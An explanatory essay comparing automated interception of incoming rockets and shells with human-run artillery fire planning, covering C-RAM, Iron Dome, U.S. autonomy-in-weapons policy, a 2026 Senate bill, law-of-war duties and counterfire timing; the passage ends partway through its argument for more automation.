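# Why militaries automate the interception of artillery but keep people in charge of artillery fire plans

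## What interception and fire planning each require

Artillery is the branch of an army that fires guns, mortars, rockets and missiles at long range, usually at targets the crews cannot see. Soldiers call the use of such weapons against distant targets *fires*. The term also covers weapons outside the artillery. *Fire Support* (2011), a U.S. Army manual since replaced, lists weapons including mortars, cannon, naval guns, helicopters, aircraft and drones.

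Armed forces have automated defence against artillery much further than they have automated its use. An automated interception system detects an incoming shell or rocket, tracks it and shoots at it, while a person supervises or gives brief consent. Warships have carried guns that can do this since 1980, and the U.S. Army has had them on land since 2005. A fire plan is a coordinated schedule of which targets the guns will strike, when, with which weapons and how much ammunition, and for what purpose. Software helps to draft it, but commanders and their staffs decide. How far to automate either job is a question about delegation, which means letting a machine make a decision that a person would otherwise make, whether or not a person can still stop it.

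### Interception, from radar to gun

The American land system is called C-RAM, for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. The Army assembled it for its bases in Iraq. According to the U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* (2011), a short programme summary, equipment reached the field eight months after the Army validated the request in September 2004. The engineers could work this quickly because they mostly connected existing equipment: radars, an air defence command network, and the Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that the U.S. Navy first installed on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against missiles.

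An engagement begins with radar. A mortar bomb has no engine and no pilot, so gravity and air resistance fix its path, and the same is true of a simple rocket once its motor has burned out. A few radar readings are therefore enough to work out where the round was launched and where it will land. According to the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), one of the C-RAM radars scans in all directions to about 7.5 kilometres and estimates both points. The command software then matches the tracks from several radars and alerts the gun and the alarms.

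The machine then sorts the projectiles by itself. The gun's radar passes a projectile on for close tracking only if it threatens the area the gun protects, so a rocket headed for an empty field gets no response. The alarm sounds only in the danger zone unless the site commander wants it wider. In DVIDS's *C-RAM system protects deployed service members*, a story from the U.S. military's news service, a soldier said people have 10 seconds to get into a bunker. Warnings are far more common than intercepts. *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) reported that the system in Iraq gave more than 1,500 local warnings and made 100 intercepts from July 2005 to the spring of 2008.

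A person then confirms the target. On the training course in the U.S. Army's *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors*, a sergeant watches the radar screen and the gun crew waits for his word. The U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* describes the same step, with a human operator "certifying the target". The current model of the gun has a control station and an infrared camera that help a crew on land confirm what is coming in, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from RTX, the manufacturer's parent company. In the seconds available, the operator can hardly do more than check that the track is a projectile and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The work is also very uneven. Lawrence (2009), in *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets*, followed an operator who sat through six months of silent shifts before the system first alerted him to real rockets, which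 he was tracking within seconds.

The gun fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. Army Technology's *C-RAM system* describes an exercise in Oklahoma in which a four-second burst, or 200 to 300 shells at those rates, stopped the incoming round. Shells that miss fall to the ground, so the land version uses ammunition that destroys itself in flight. Raytheon, which makes the gun, noted in a 2007 presentation that the standard naval round "could be lethal".

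Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, does the same job over a much larger area, with guided missiles instead of a gun. A radar detects the rocket soon after launch, a control unit computes where it will fall, and the system does not fire at rockets heading for open ground. Holding fire matters for both cost and safety, since each interceptor costs tens of thousands of dollars and a launcher holds only twenty. A crew in the control unit oversees the launches. Israeli towns next to Gaza have about 15 seconds between siren and impact, and Tel Aviv has about a minute and a half.

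Both systems need fairly little information, and sensors can measure nearly all of it: where the projectile is, how fast it is moving, and where it will land. People make the hard judgements about what deserves protection earlier, when they choose the gun's site and draw the boundary of the defended area. The machine then applies those decisions to each arriving round.

### A fire plan for one brigade

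According to the U.S. Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), a brigade, which has a few thousand soldiers, is realistically the lowest level at which a formal targeting process takes place. Brigade planners normally look 24 to 48 hours ahead, though a commander can shorten the cycle to between 6 and 12 hours. The Army divides targeting into four functions that overlap and repeat: decide, detect, deliver, and assess.

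Suppose a brigade has orders to cross a river at 05:30 two days from now and take the ridge on the far side. It has 18 howitzers and some mortars, and it can ask its division for rockets. The brigade follows the Army's actual planning steps.

The plan starts from the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and desired result. Here the commander wants two battalions on the ridge by noon with the road bridge still usable, because the division's tanks have to follow over it. Her guidance for the fires is that the enemy's guns must not be able to hit the crossing, the town downstream must stay untouched, and half the ammunition must be left at noon. None of this information comes from sensors. Another commander with the same brigade and the same enemy might accept a wrecked bridge in exchange for a faster crossing, which would require a different plan.

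The intelligence staff then proposes targets. In this case there are five:

- a battery of six howitzers behind a wood, 12 kilometres beyond the river
- an observation post on the ridge, from which the enemy directs those howitzers
- an infantry company in trenches along the ridge
- a command post in a farmhouse, 250 metres from a clinic
- a tank company in reserve, somewhere to the east

To rank the targets, the staff has to distinguish between what the U.S. Army calls high-value targets, which the enemy commander requires for his mission, and high-payoff targets, whose loss contributes significantly to the success of the friendly plan. The command post is a high-value target. But if the enemy company on the ridge will fight from its trenches with or without orders, striking the command post does little for the crossing, so the staff puts it fourth. The ranking also changes with the phase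 of the battle. Before 05:30 the observation post comes first, because the howitzers are much less dangerous without someone to direct them. Once the brigade holds the ridge, the tanks move to the top.

Staffs set standards, which vary by weapon, for how exact and how recent a target's location must be before anyone shoots at it. In the manual's example, an enemy battery must be located to within 150 metres for cannon, but only to within a kilometre for attack aircraft. How recent the location must be also depends on dwell time, which is how long a target of that type normally stays in one place. If a drone saw the six howitzers at two in the afternoon and such a battery usually moves after three hours, by evening the staff has only a suspected target, and somebody has to look again.

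The choice of weapon and ammunition depends on the effect the commander wants. The brigade needs the howitzers destroyed, or at least out of action for a morning. It needs the observation post blinded for only an hour, which smoke can do. The defending infantry have to keep their heads down until the attackers are close. Because of the clinic, the brigade can use only a single guided round on the farmhouse. Planners call this matching of means to effects weaponeering, and they do much of the calculation with software that estimates the damage a given munition will do. They then have to work within what the brigade has. An hour of smoke uses most of its smoke shells and occupies a third of its guns. Hitting the howitzers behind the wood calls for the division's rockets, but other brigades want those too, and the request has to go in early enough to fit the division's timetable.

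So the staff draws up more than one course of action, the military term for a candidate plan. One strikes the enemy howitzers at 03:00, when the division can spare its rockets, but warns the enemy that an attack is coming. Another opens fire on every target at 05:15, which preserves surprise but spreads 18 guns over too many tasks. The staff tests each plan against the enemy's likely reactions before the commander picks one. Suppose she picks the early strike.

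The fires have to fit the troops' movement. The smoke must be thick before the first boat enters the water. Shells must fall on the trenches until the leading infantry are a few hundred metres away, then shift to ground behind the ridge. If the guns shift a minute late, they kill the attackers, and if they shift a minute early, the defenders can get back to their machine guns. The planners schedule four of the five targets at fixed times and make the tank company an on-call target. They choose a narrow stretch of road where it will probably pass, prepare the firing data, and wait for an observer to report it there. If the boats arrive twenty minutes late, the planners have to move all these times, and the smoke may run out.

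The next step is clearance of fires, the checks that a strike will not hit friendly troops, aircraft or protected places. These must be complete before anyone may fire. The brigade has scouts hidden on the far bank, so the staff draws an area around them into which nobody may shoot. A helicopter route for the wounded crosses the path of the shells, so either the pilots or the gunners must wait. Failures at this step are one cause of friendly fire. The clinic is on a no-strike list, and the farmhouse is on a list of restricted targets, which the brigade may attack only under certain conditions, such as with a particular weapon or at a particular time of day. The staff must also estimate the likely harm to civilians, and the law of war forbids the strike if that harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the commander expects. The manual has no formula for comparing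 the two, so the commander weighs them with a military lawyer's advice.

After a meeting where several staff branches give their views, the commander approves the target list and the attack guidance. Observers, gunners and the infantry rehearse. Each target has a main observer and a substitute, who both have to know what effect the commander wants and how long it should last.

After the rockets hit the wood at 03:00, the plan has to change in response to what the enemy does. At 05:50 a drone finds three of the howitzers, which had moved at midnight, in the yard of a school. The guns that could reach them are making smoke for soldiers who are in the water. A strike on the yard needs a new estimate of the danger to civilians and a new check of the airspace, and someone has to decide which soldiers will go without cover. This is still planning, but it has to be done in minutes, while the first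 version had two days. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Fire Support Planning*, a text for new officers, describes planning at this stage as often working from the bottom up, with front-line units finding targets and recommending changes to the list.

### Counterfire

Counterfire is aimed at the enemy's guns and launchers rather than the shells they have fired. It falls between interception and fire planning. Like interception, it starts with a radar track of the shell's path, but it traces that path back to the weapon. According to the U.S. Army's air defence manual, the radar with the 7.5-kilometre range can feed the interception system in one mode and help find the mortar in the other.

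In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), an artillery officer distinguishes proactive counterfire, which hits enemy guns before they open fire, from reactive counterfire, which fires back after they do. The brigade's 03:00 rocket strike was proactive and went through the whole planning process. Reactive counterfire must happen within minutes. A radar locates the weapon, a cell of staff officers validates the target and checks the airspace with its other users, a fire direction centre computes the firing data, and the guns fire, ideally before the enemy crew drives away.

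The weak point of reactive counterfire is that a radar fix shows only where a weapon was when it fired, not whether it is still there or what is around it. The launcher may have moved, and a family may live in the next house. Interception mostly avoids this problem because the radar tracks the shell itself, which is in the air and away from homes. Reactive counterfire therefore has some of the speed and geometry of interception, but also the doubts about people, places and aircraft that slow down a fire plan.

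| | Interception | Reactive counterfire | Fire plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Minutes | Usually one or two days, then minutes for changes |
| Kinds of target | Shells, mortar bombs and rockets in flight | Guns and launchers that have just fired | Troops, vehicles, guns, headquarters, buildings, sometimes individuals |
| Information needed | Path and impact point of the projectile; the defended area; friendly aircraft nearby | Launch point; whether the weapon is still there; what stands around it; aircraft in the way | Commander's intent; enemy positions and likely reactions; own movements; ammunition; protected places; legal limits |
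| Who can be harmed by an error | People under a missed projectile or falling debris; crews of friendly aircraft | People near the launch point; friendly troops and aircraft | Civilians and friendly troops across the whole area; soldiers whose attack depends on the fires |
| Whether success can be measured | Yes, almost at once | In part: a silent gun may be destroyed or may have moved | In part: damage is often visible, its effect on the enemy is an inference |

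The difference in the last row is large. When attackers aimed five rockets at Kabul airport on the last day of the American withdrawal in 2021, the Pentagon could account for all of them. The C-RAM gun had shot down one, three had landed outside the airfield, and one had landed inside without effect, Defense Daily reported. Nobody can produce such a tally for the river crossing. The U.S. Army assesses a strike by the physical damage, the loss of the target's function, and the effect on the larger enemy system. Staffs can observe only the physical damage fairly directly and must infer the rest from intelligence. Assessment and the search for new targets also compete for the same drones and radars. Even a complete assessment would not show whether opening fire at 05:15 would have led to fewer deaths than the plan the commander chose.

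### Degrees of delegation

A machine can have more or less of a decision. Four degrees cover the cases that matter here:

- The machine proposes. It suggests targets, weapons or whole plans, and people decide and carry out the decision.
- The machine acts on consent. It prepares the engagement and carries it out once a person approves.
- The machine acts unless stopped. It goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can break off.
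- The machine acts alone, and nobody is in a position to intervene in time.

Military writers usually describe this in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, nothing is fired until a person approves. This includes both machines that propose an action and machines that act once a person consents. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. When the machine acts alone, the human is out of the loop.

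Software that only proposes actions is called a decision-support system. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes current AI-based versions that take in many kinds of reports and images, generate suggestions for each user's role, let users build their own displays, share one picture of the situation among headquarters, and exchange data with older systems so that nobody has to retype it. They also automate many of the steps that follow a decision, such as writing the order and sending it to the unit that will fire. Automating those steps comes close to acting on consent, because if one click on a proposed target also sends the order to the guns, few steps remain between the suggestion and the shot.

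Interception systems can often work at several degrees of automation, and their operators choose among them. Raytheon offered the land-based gun with "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated operation". The U.S. Navy says the shipboard version can search, evaluate, track, engage and confirm a kill autonomously, because, as Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, such guns exist to respond faster than people can react. Patriot and Aegis, two larger American air defence systems, have been able to engage aircraft and missiles automatically since the 1980s, provided that their operators have activated that mode, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The C-RAM gun could therefore fire without the sergeant whose word its crew awaits, and he is there because the Army wants him there.

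A military can also delegate more to machines at some stages of a job than at others. The clearest proposal for doing so concerns drones, which are harder to handle than shells because a drone may be one's own. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, Grigoraș and Mușat divide the defence into detecting, identifying, deciding and defeating. They object that operators of the American command network, which also links the C-RAM radars and guns, still examine each drone track by hand and trigger weapons one at a time, a process that a swarm could overwhelm. They propose that a person, assisted by AI, identify a target as hostile, and that the machine then choose the weapon and carry out the engagement under supervision. They would accept full autonomy where firing carries little risk or the threat is severe.

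A fire plan divides in the same way, but into many more parts. In the river crossing, software could propose the smoke schedule and recompute it when the boats run late, and few officers would object. It could hold the guided round for the farmhouse until the commander consents. For the tank company, if the machine acted unless stopped, then once a sensor classified the vehicles on the narrow road as tanks, somebody at headquarters would have only the delay before the guns fired to notice that they were the division's own.

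## The case for automating interception and keeping fire plans with people

The American military currently lets machines shoot down incoming shells but has people decide what the army's own guns will strike. Some people want to automate more of the fires process, and others want a person to control every use of force, including interception. People with a view between these two think the current division is about right.

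The argument for this view does not depend on machines being bad at planning. It depends on how narrow the task of interception is. In its strongest form it has seven premises:

1. An incoming shell, mortar bomb or rocket is plainly a military object. Nobody is on board, it has no civilian use, and its path through the air is enough to identify it.
2. Waiting is fatal. The people underneath may have ten seconds, and a careful human decision takes longer than that.
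3. The permitted response is narrow. The machine may destroy that one object, in the air, near a place that people have chosen to defend.
4. Engineers can test the task. They can fire real rounds at the system on a range and count how many it stops.
5. Where all four conditions hold, a commander can make the necessary judgements beforehand, and a machine that applies them will save lives at a small added risk.
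6. A fire plan needs judgements about what each target is worth, what the operation is for, and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. The answers change during the battle, so a commander cannot settle them all beforehand, and no test range can supply the right ones.
7. A fire plan usually leaves hours for these judgements, so keeping people in charge costs little.

Armies may automate interception, with a person watching, but should leave the decisions in a fire plan to commanders and their staffs.

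The need for speed would not by itself justify automating interception but not fire plans, because counterfire is urgent too. In an example from the Lieber Institute, a launcher fires a rocket at an enemy weapon 50 kilometres away. The flight takes about a minute, which leaves at best one or two minutes to check the target, clear the airspace, get approval and send the order before the enemy moves. A gun that escapes will fire again. But it may be beside an occupied house, so counterfire is not a narrow task, even though it is urgent. If urgency were enough to justify automation, it would also justify automating most of a fire plan once the battle had started.

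The premise about military objects holds for shells and mortar bombs. It is much weaker for aircraft and drones, which may be friendly or civilian. The argument therefore supports C-RAM guns more strongly than Patriot, which can engage aircraft automatically.

Interception also involves some value judgements. If more rockets arrive together than an Iron Dome launcher has interceptors, some will get through, and somebody must have decided whether a power station matters more than a block of flats. Defenders of the position can reply that people rank such sites in advance and the ranking stays valid for weeks. The two jobs differ mainly in how long a human judgement stays valid. In the river crossing, the ranking of targets changed within a morning.

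Facts about targets on the ground also go out of date. American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran. The school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A radar track of a shell can't go out of date like this, because the shell lands within seconds. The case supports the premise that ground targets are hard to judge, but not the idea that people judge them well, since the Pentagon maintains that people make its critical operational decisions.

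The premise about time is the weakest. It holds for the first version of a plan but not for changes made during the battle, such as the change over the howitzers in the schoolyard. Some parts of the plan, such as recomputing the smoke schedule, require almost no value judgement. The argument is strongest for choosing targets and accepting risk to other people, and it gives little reason to keep software from doing the arithmetic.

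### How American policy draws the line

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The newer text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- An *autonomous weapon system* can, after someone has activated it, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
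- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous one whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version omits "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

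A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones he has selected, and choose when to fire, but the operator must decide which targets to engage. He may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

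All these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined the phrase. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the conditions in which a weapon operates.

Under the more specific requirements, a weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Under these rules, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where to put a gun, what area it protects and when to turn on its automatic mode, without approving each shot.

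Autonomous weapons also normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans or results are adequate, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. If the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process for urgent military need.

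The U.S. Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, and one exemption describes C-RAM almost exactly. It covers operator-supervised systems that select and engage materiel targets for local defence against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations with people in them. This wording contains much of the argument from narrowness, because it limits the weapon to engaging objects rather than people, in defence of a particular place, when an attack leaves little time. The exemption removes only the senior review, so testing, legal review and the standard of human judgement still apply.

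The exemption has since grown. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) limited it to defending manned installations, vehicles, ships and aircraft, and barred weapons used under it from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version, limited to materiel targets, also allows networked defence, in which the weapon is not at the base it protects. A further exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and other uncrewed craft. In those cases there may be nobody under attack, so the premise that waiting is fatal no longer applies in the same sense.

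The table applies the 2023 rules to the examples used so far. The last row depends on a disputed reading.

| Use | Probable category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| C-RAM gun with an automatic mode, crew watching | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon for local defence | No |
| Guided rocket fired at a howitzer battery that an officer selected | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Software that ranks targets and drafts a fire plan for a staff | Outside the directive, or a supporting part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
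| Software that selects targets and directs guns without anyone's approval | Autonomous weapon, if software and guns count as one system | Yes, before development and before fielding |

### What the directive does not require

The 2023 directive contains no general rule that a human must be in the loop, though officials sometimes describe it as if it did. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be a fair description of practice, but the directive's category of autonomous weapons is for systems that need no further human input.

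The directive also does not ban any weapon. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters this at the time. An army that wanted a machine to run a whole fire plan would have to get the required approvals and pass testing and legal review. Supporters of the present division can cite the directive as evidence that officials consider local defence a special case, but not as a ban on automating anything else.

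Practice is often stricter than the rules. Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. As with the sergeant at the C-RAM gun, somebody chose to keep a person in that role, and a later commander could choose differently without breaking the directive.

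The rules are looser still for planning software. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it counts a weapon as autonomous only if it both selects and engages targets. A program that only proposes targets or drafts plans is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and an army can adopt it without the senior review, even if the staff comes to rely on it heavily.

*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that people apply the definition too narrowly. It concerns what a system does, so it already fits software that selects targets and commands the weapons that strike them, but people still apply it mainly to the drone or the munition. Bondar and Mande want it applied to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether that agent is inside a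 munition or is software directing the force. They also urge the military to start experimenting with autonomy now. Just Security likewise finds it unclear where the directive places AI agents that plan and carry out actions in several steps.

Suppose software selects a target and sends the order to a howitzer, whose crew loads and fires. The howitzer considered alone is not autonomous, because a person fires it. But the crew cannot see the target and did not select it. If the test is who selects the target, the software and howitzer together are an autonomous weapon, and the exemption for local defence would not cover them because they would be attacking. The directive has to be read this second way to protect human control of fire plans.

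### The 2026 revision and the Senate bill

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue the update and required it to review the text every year afterwards. The update is supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that the systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A person on the loop could satisfy that definition, and the memorandum does not require the Pentagon to mandate a person in the loop.

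The order came after a dispute over similar limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Arms Control Today reported. Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, a restriction that the directive does not contain. The Pentagon took coercive measures against the company.

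Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He worried that a rapid update might speed up fielding, shorten testing, or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz, by then out of government, told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by writing the central role of human decisions into law.

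The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The press seems not to have reported a revised directive by early December, though the department could have issued one with little publicity. Meanwhile, the department has been reorganising to use autonomous weapons more widely. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which a new command would begin operating by 1 October 2027. The deadlines Vincent lists concern guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, new legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not a revised directive.

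On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the directive's review process into law and define in more detail what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The committee also encouraged the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as possible.

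One clause of the bill would apply directly to fire planning. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive has no equivalent for software that only plans. But the clause repeats a phrase the Pentagon has not defined, and NOTUS noted that the bill does not explain it either, so a commander might comply by glancing at a machine's plan and approving it.

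These provisions were still committee language in the summer of 2026. The full Senate had not taken up the bill when NOTUS wrote about it in June, and such clauses can change or disappear before both chambers agree on a final text.

### The law of war

Commanders also have legal duties that do not depend on Pentagon policy. Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard and a law student, applied them to counterfire in two articles that the Lieber Institute published in April 2026. She relied on the Defense Department's Law of War Manual and considered three systems, none of which fires a weapon. Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors into a ranked queue of targets. TITAN is a ground station that adds other intelligence to a radar fix and recommends a fire mission. ASTARTE tracks who is using the airspace, so that guns and aircraft can work in the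 same area. Ezekannagha assumed that all three are lawful in themselves and asked what legal duties their users have.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An enemy gun is always a military objective, which makes distinction easier for counterfire, but only while the gun is still at the launch point. Commanders must take feasible steps to verify the target, such as checking the location against no-strike lists or confirming the target with another sensor. Software can speed up these checks.

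*Proportionality* is the legal rule against excessive harm to civilians. Ezekannagha sees the greatest legal risk in a commander accepting a machine's recommendation as though the system had already assessed proportionality. The software may estimate how many people are in a building, but the commander remains responsible for deciding whether the attack is worth the risk to them.

*Good faith* means that decision-makers must honestly assess the information available to them. It protects a commander from blame for facts that came out only later, but it also obliges her to consider what she could have known, and AI systems expand what she could have known. Ezekannagha concludes that commanders must understand how these tools work, and she leaves open whether a commander who fails to use one might breach the duty. People can therefore stay in charge of fire plans and still use software in them,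 and good faith could even require them to use it.

Her last argument is about the fire command, the order that tells the guns what to shoot and how. She argues that if operators cannot modify or override a system's fire command, the system has in effect made the judgement about distinction or proportionality, even when a human formally authorises the shot. She therefore asks for fire commands that people can edit, staff with enough training to evaluate weapons and effects themselves, and regular checks that the software still reflects the commander's guidance. Suppose that in the river crossing the software proposed four unguided shells for the farmhouse near the clinic. An officer would have to be able to change that to one guided round, postpone it or cancel it, so a screen with only an "approve" button would not be enough.

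Legal duties also vary with the time available, which supports the distinction between interception and planning. Commanders may act on incomplete information and take fewer precautions in reactive counterfire, provided they act in good faith, but they must do more in deliberate planning, when more checks are feasible. An army with two days to plan its fires could hardly justify taking only as much care as is acceptable when it has ten seconds to stop a shell.

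But the articles do not support a strict separation. Ezekannagha accepts that units will build the commander's attack guidance, no-strike lists and limits on civilian harm into the software. She wants rules about who may change those settings, a named person responsible for the system at each level of command, and frequent checks of the data. People would then make part of the proportionality judgement beforehand, much as they do when they draw the defended area around a base. She also concludes only that the systems should "likely" preserve some human involvement. The articles give one officer's reading of an American manual, and other states and lawyers may read the law differently.

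Critics can object that the law does not require human judgement for each attack. Its rules bind the people who plan and decide on attacks but do not set a number of decisions per shot. A commander may lawfully order a barrage of hundreds of shells after one assessment. Under the manual, subordinates may decide on a commander's behalf, and she need not be everywhere. Governments and campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons seek firmer duties of human control, which suggests that existing law does not clearly contain them. If this is right, a commander could assess a machine-run fire plan once, the evening before, and let it run.

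The objection is correct about single shots, but the case for keeping fire plans with people rests only on the more modest claim that a commander's assessment covers the circumstances she could reasonably foresee. When she turns on a C-RAM gun, she can foresee nearly everything that matters, because it will fire only at shells and rockets, over ground she has already considered. When she approves a fire plan in the evening, she has assessed howitzers behind a wood. If they then move to a schoolyard, her assessment doesn't cover a strike there, or what destroying them would be worth once half the brigade is across the river. That strike needs a new judgement, and under present law a person is responsible for making it.

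This answer makes the need for a person depend on changes in the situation, but some parts of a fire plan change very little. If shells are due to fall at 05:15 on trenches far from any civilian, the evening's assessment may well be good enough, and a machine could carry out that part of the plan without a further decision. The answer also assumes that software cannot yet recognise when an assessment has expired, or make a sound new one. If software could do both reliably, the argument from narrowness would be much weaker, and the case for a person would have to rest on the law's assignment of responsibility to humans.

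## The case for handing over more of the fires process

The case for keeping people in charge of fire plans is weakest where it assumes they will have hours to exercise judgement. Advocates of more automation expect staffs to have much less time in future wars. General John Murray, then in charge of modernising the U.S. Army, told a conference on the law of war in 2021 that chances for commanders to gather people around a map and discuss a plan, or even whether it was lawful, would be "few and far between", Breaking Defense reported. Murray did not say what should replace those discussions.

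Supporters of more automation also argue that more weapons may arrive at once than officers can examine one at a time, and they point out that the Army wants to run its command posts with fewer soldiers. An enemy that lets machines decide may act faster than an army that waits for people, and the slower side loses guns and soldiers. On this view, an army has to take into account the lives it loses by keeping people in control.

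American officials who argue for more automation in the fires process mostly want less human work at each step, and in air defence they want machines that can fire without waiting for human consent. They seldom ask for a machine that runs a whole fire plan.

### The counterfire time budget

The argument from speed is easiest to check for counterfire, because one can add up the seconds. Take again the launcher with an enemy weapon 50 kilometres away:

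*time for the staff = time until the enemy leaves − flight time of the rocket*

The time available to fire back starts when the radar locates the launch point, seconds after the enemy fires. If the enemy leaves after two or three minutes and the rocket flies for one, the staff has one or two minutes for every other step.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the enemy's crew can leave after firing. The crew of an American M777, a towed howitzer, can take up to 7.5 minutes to move off, according to Defense News' *The case for the US Army to procure the KNDS RCH 155* (2026), an opinion article in favour of buying a German self-propelled gun. Against a gun that slow, the staff would have six and a half minutes. A crew that drives off within a minute of its first shot escapes even if the staff needs no time.

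| Step | What sets its length | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Radar fix | The radar; seconds | Little, since it is already fast |
| Validation | Whether another sensor can see the place | Compare existing reports at once, but not supply a missing look |
| Clearance | Aircraft, friendly troops and protected places nearby | Find conflicts at once, but not move a helicopter out of the way |
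| Approval | A person's attention, and how many headquarters must agree | Present the case faster; only delegation removes the step |
| Transmission | The network and the number of handovers | Shorten nearly all of it |
| Flight | Physics | Nothing |
| Enemy's departure | The enemy's crew and vehicle | Nothing |

According to the Lieber Institute, validation and airspace checks are the main causes of delay in counterfire. Sensors deliver data in different formats and with different degrees of confidence, and staffs sometimes update the airspace picture by hand. Every handover between the radar, the staff and the guns adds delay and a chance of error. Approval is slow mainly when several levels of command have to give it. Transmission is the simplest part to automate. The U.S. Army's *Army's developing artillery execution suite completes first end-to-end fires thread* describes how, in May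 2025, soldiers used new artillery software to send a mission to a rocket launcher, which went through the firing steps without a live rocket.

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how much time automation could save. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Russian forces can go from finding a target to hitting it in three minutes when their system works, but in other cases take thirty. A 155-millimetre shell needs 75 seconds to fly 25 kilometres, so all the other steps together take 105 seconds in the faster case and almost 29 minutes in the slower one. An army that takes thirty minutes therefore has a great deal to gain from better software, while one that already takes three would still need two minutes and 45 seconds if it removed a fifteen-second human approval.

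Ukrainian officers told RUSI that Russian counterfire was very fast and accurate when it combined radars with drones. This supports connecting sensors better, but it does not show that the Russians gained speed by taking people out of the decision. The time budget is a much stronger argument for using software in validation, clearance and transmission than for removing the person who approves.

### Numbers and staff

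Officers have more trouble keeping up when many guns fire at once. Suppose 40 enemy guns open fire over ten minutes, or four a minute, and a cell of staff officers needs two minutes to handle each. Eight cells would have to work without a pause to keep up. If software cut the human work to fifteen seconds per gun, one cell could manage, but its officers would make 40 decisions in ten minutes with no time to recheck any of them. An army without the extra staff must accept these hurried approvals, let some guns go unanswered, or allow machines to fire without approval.

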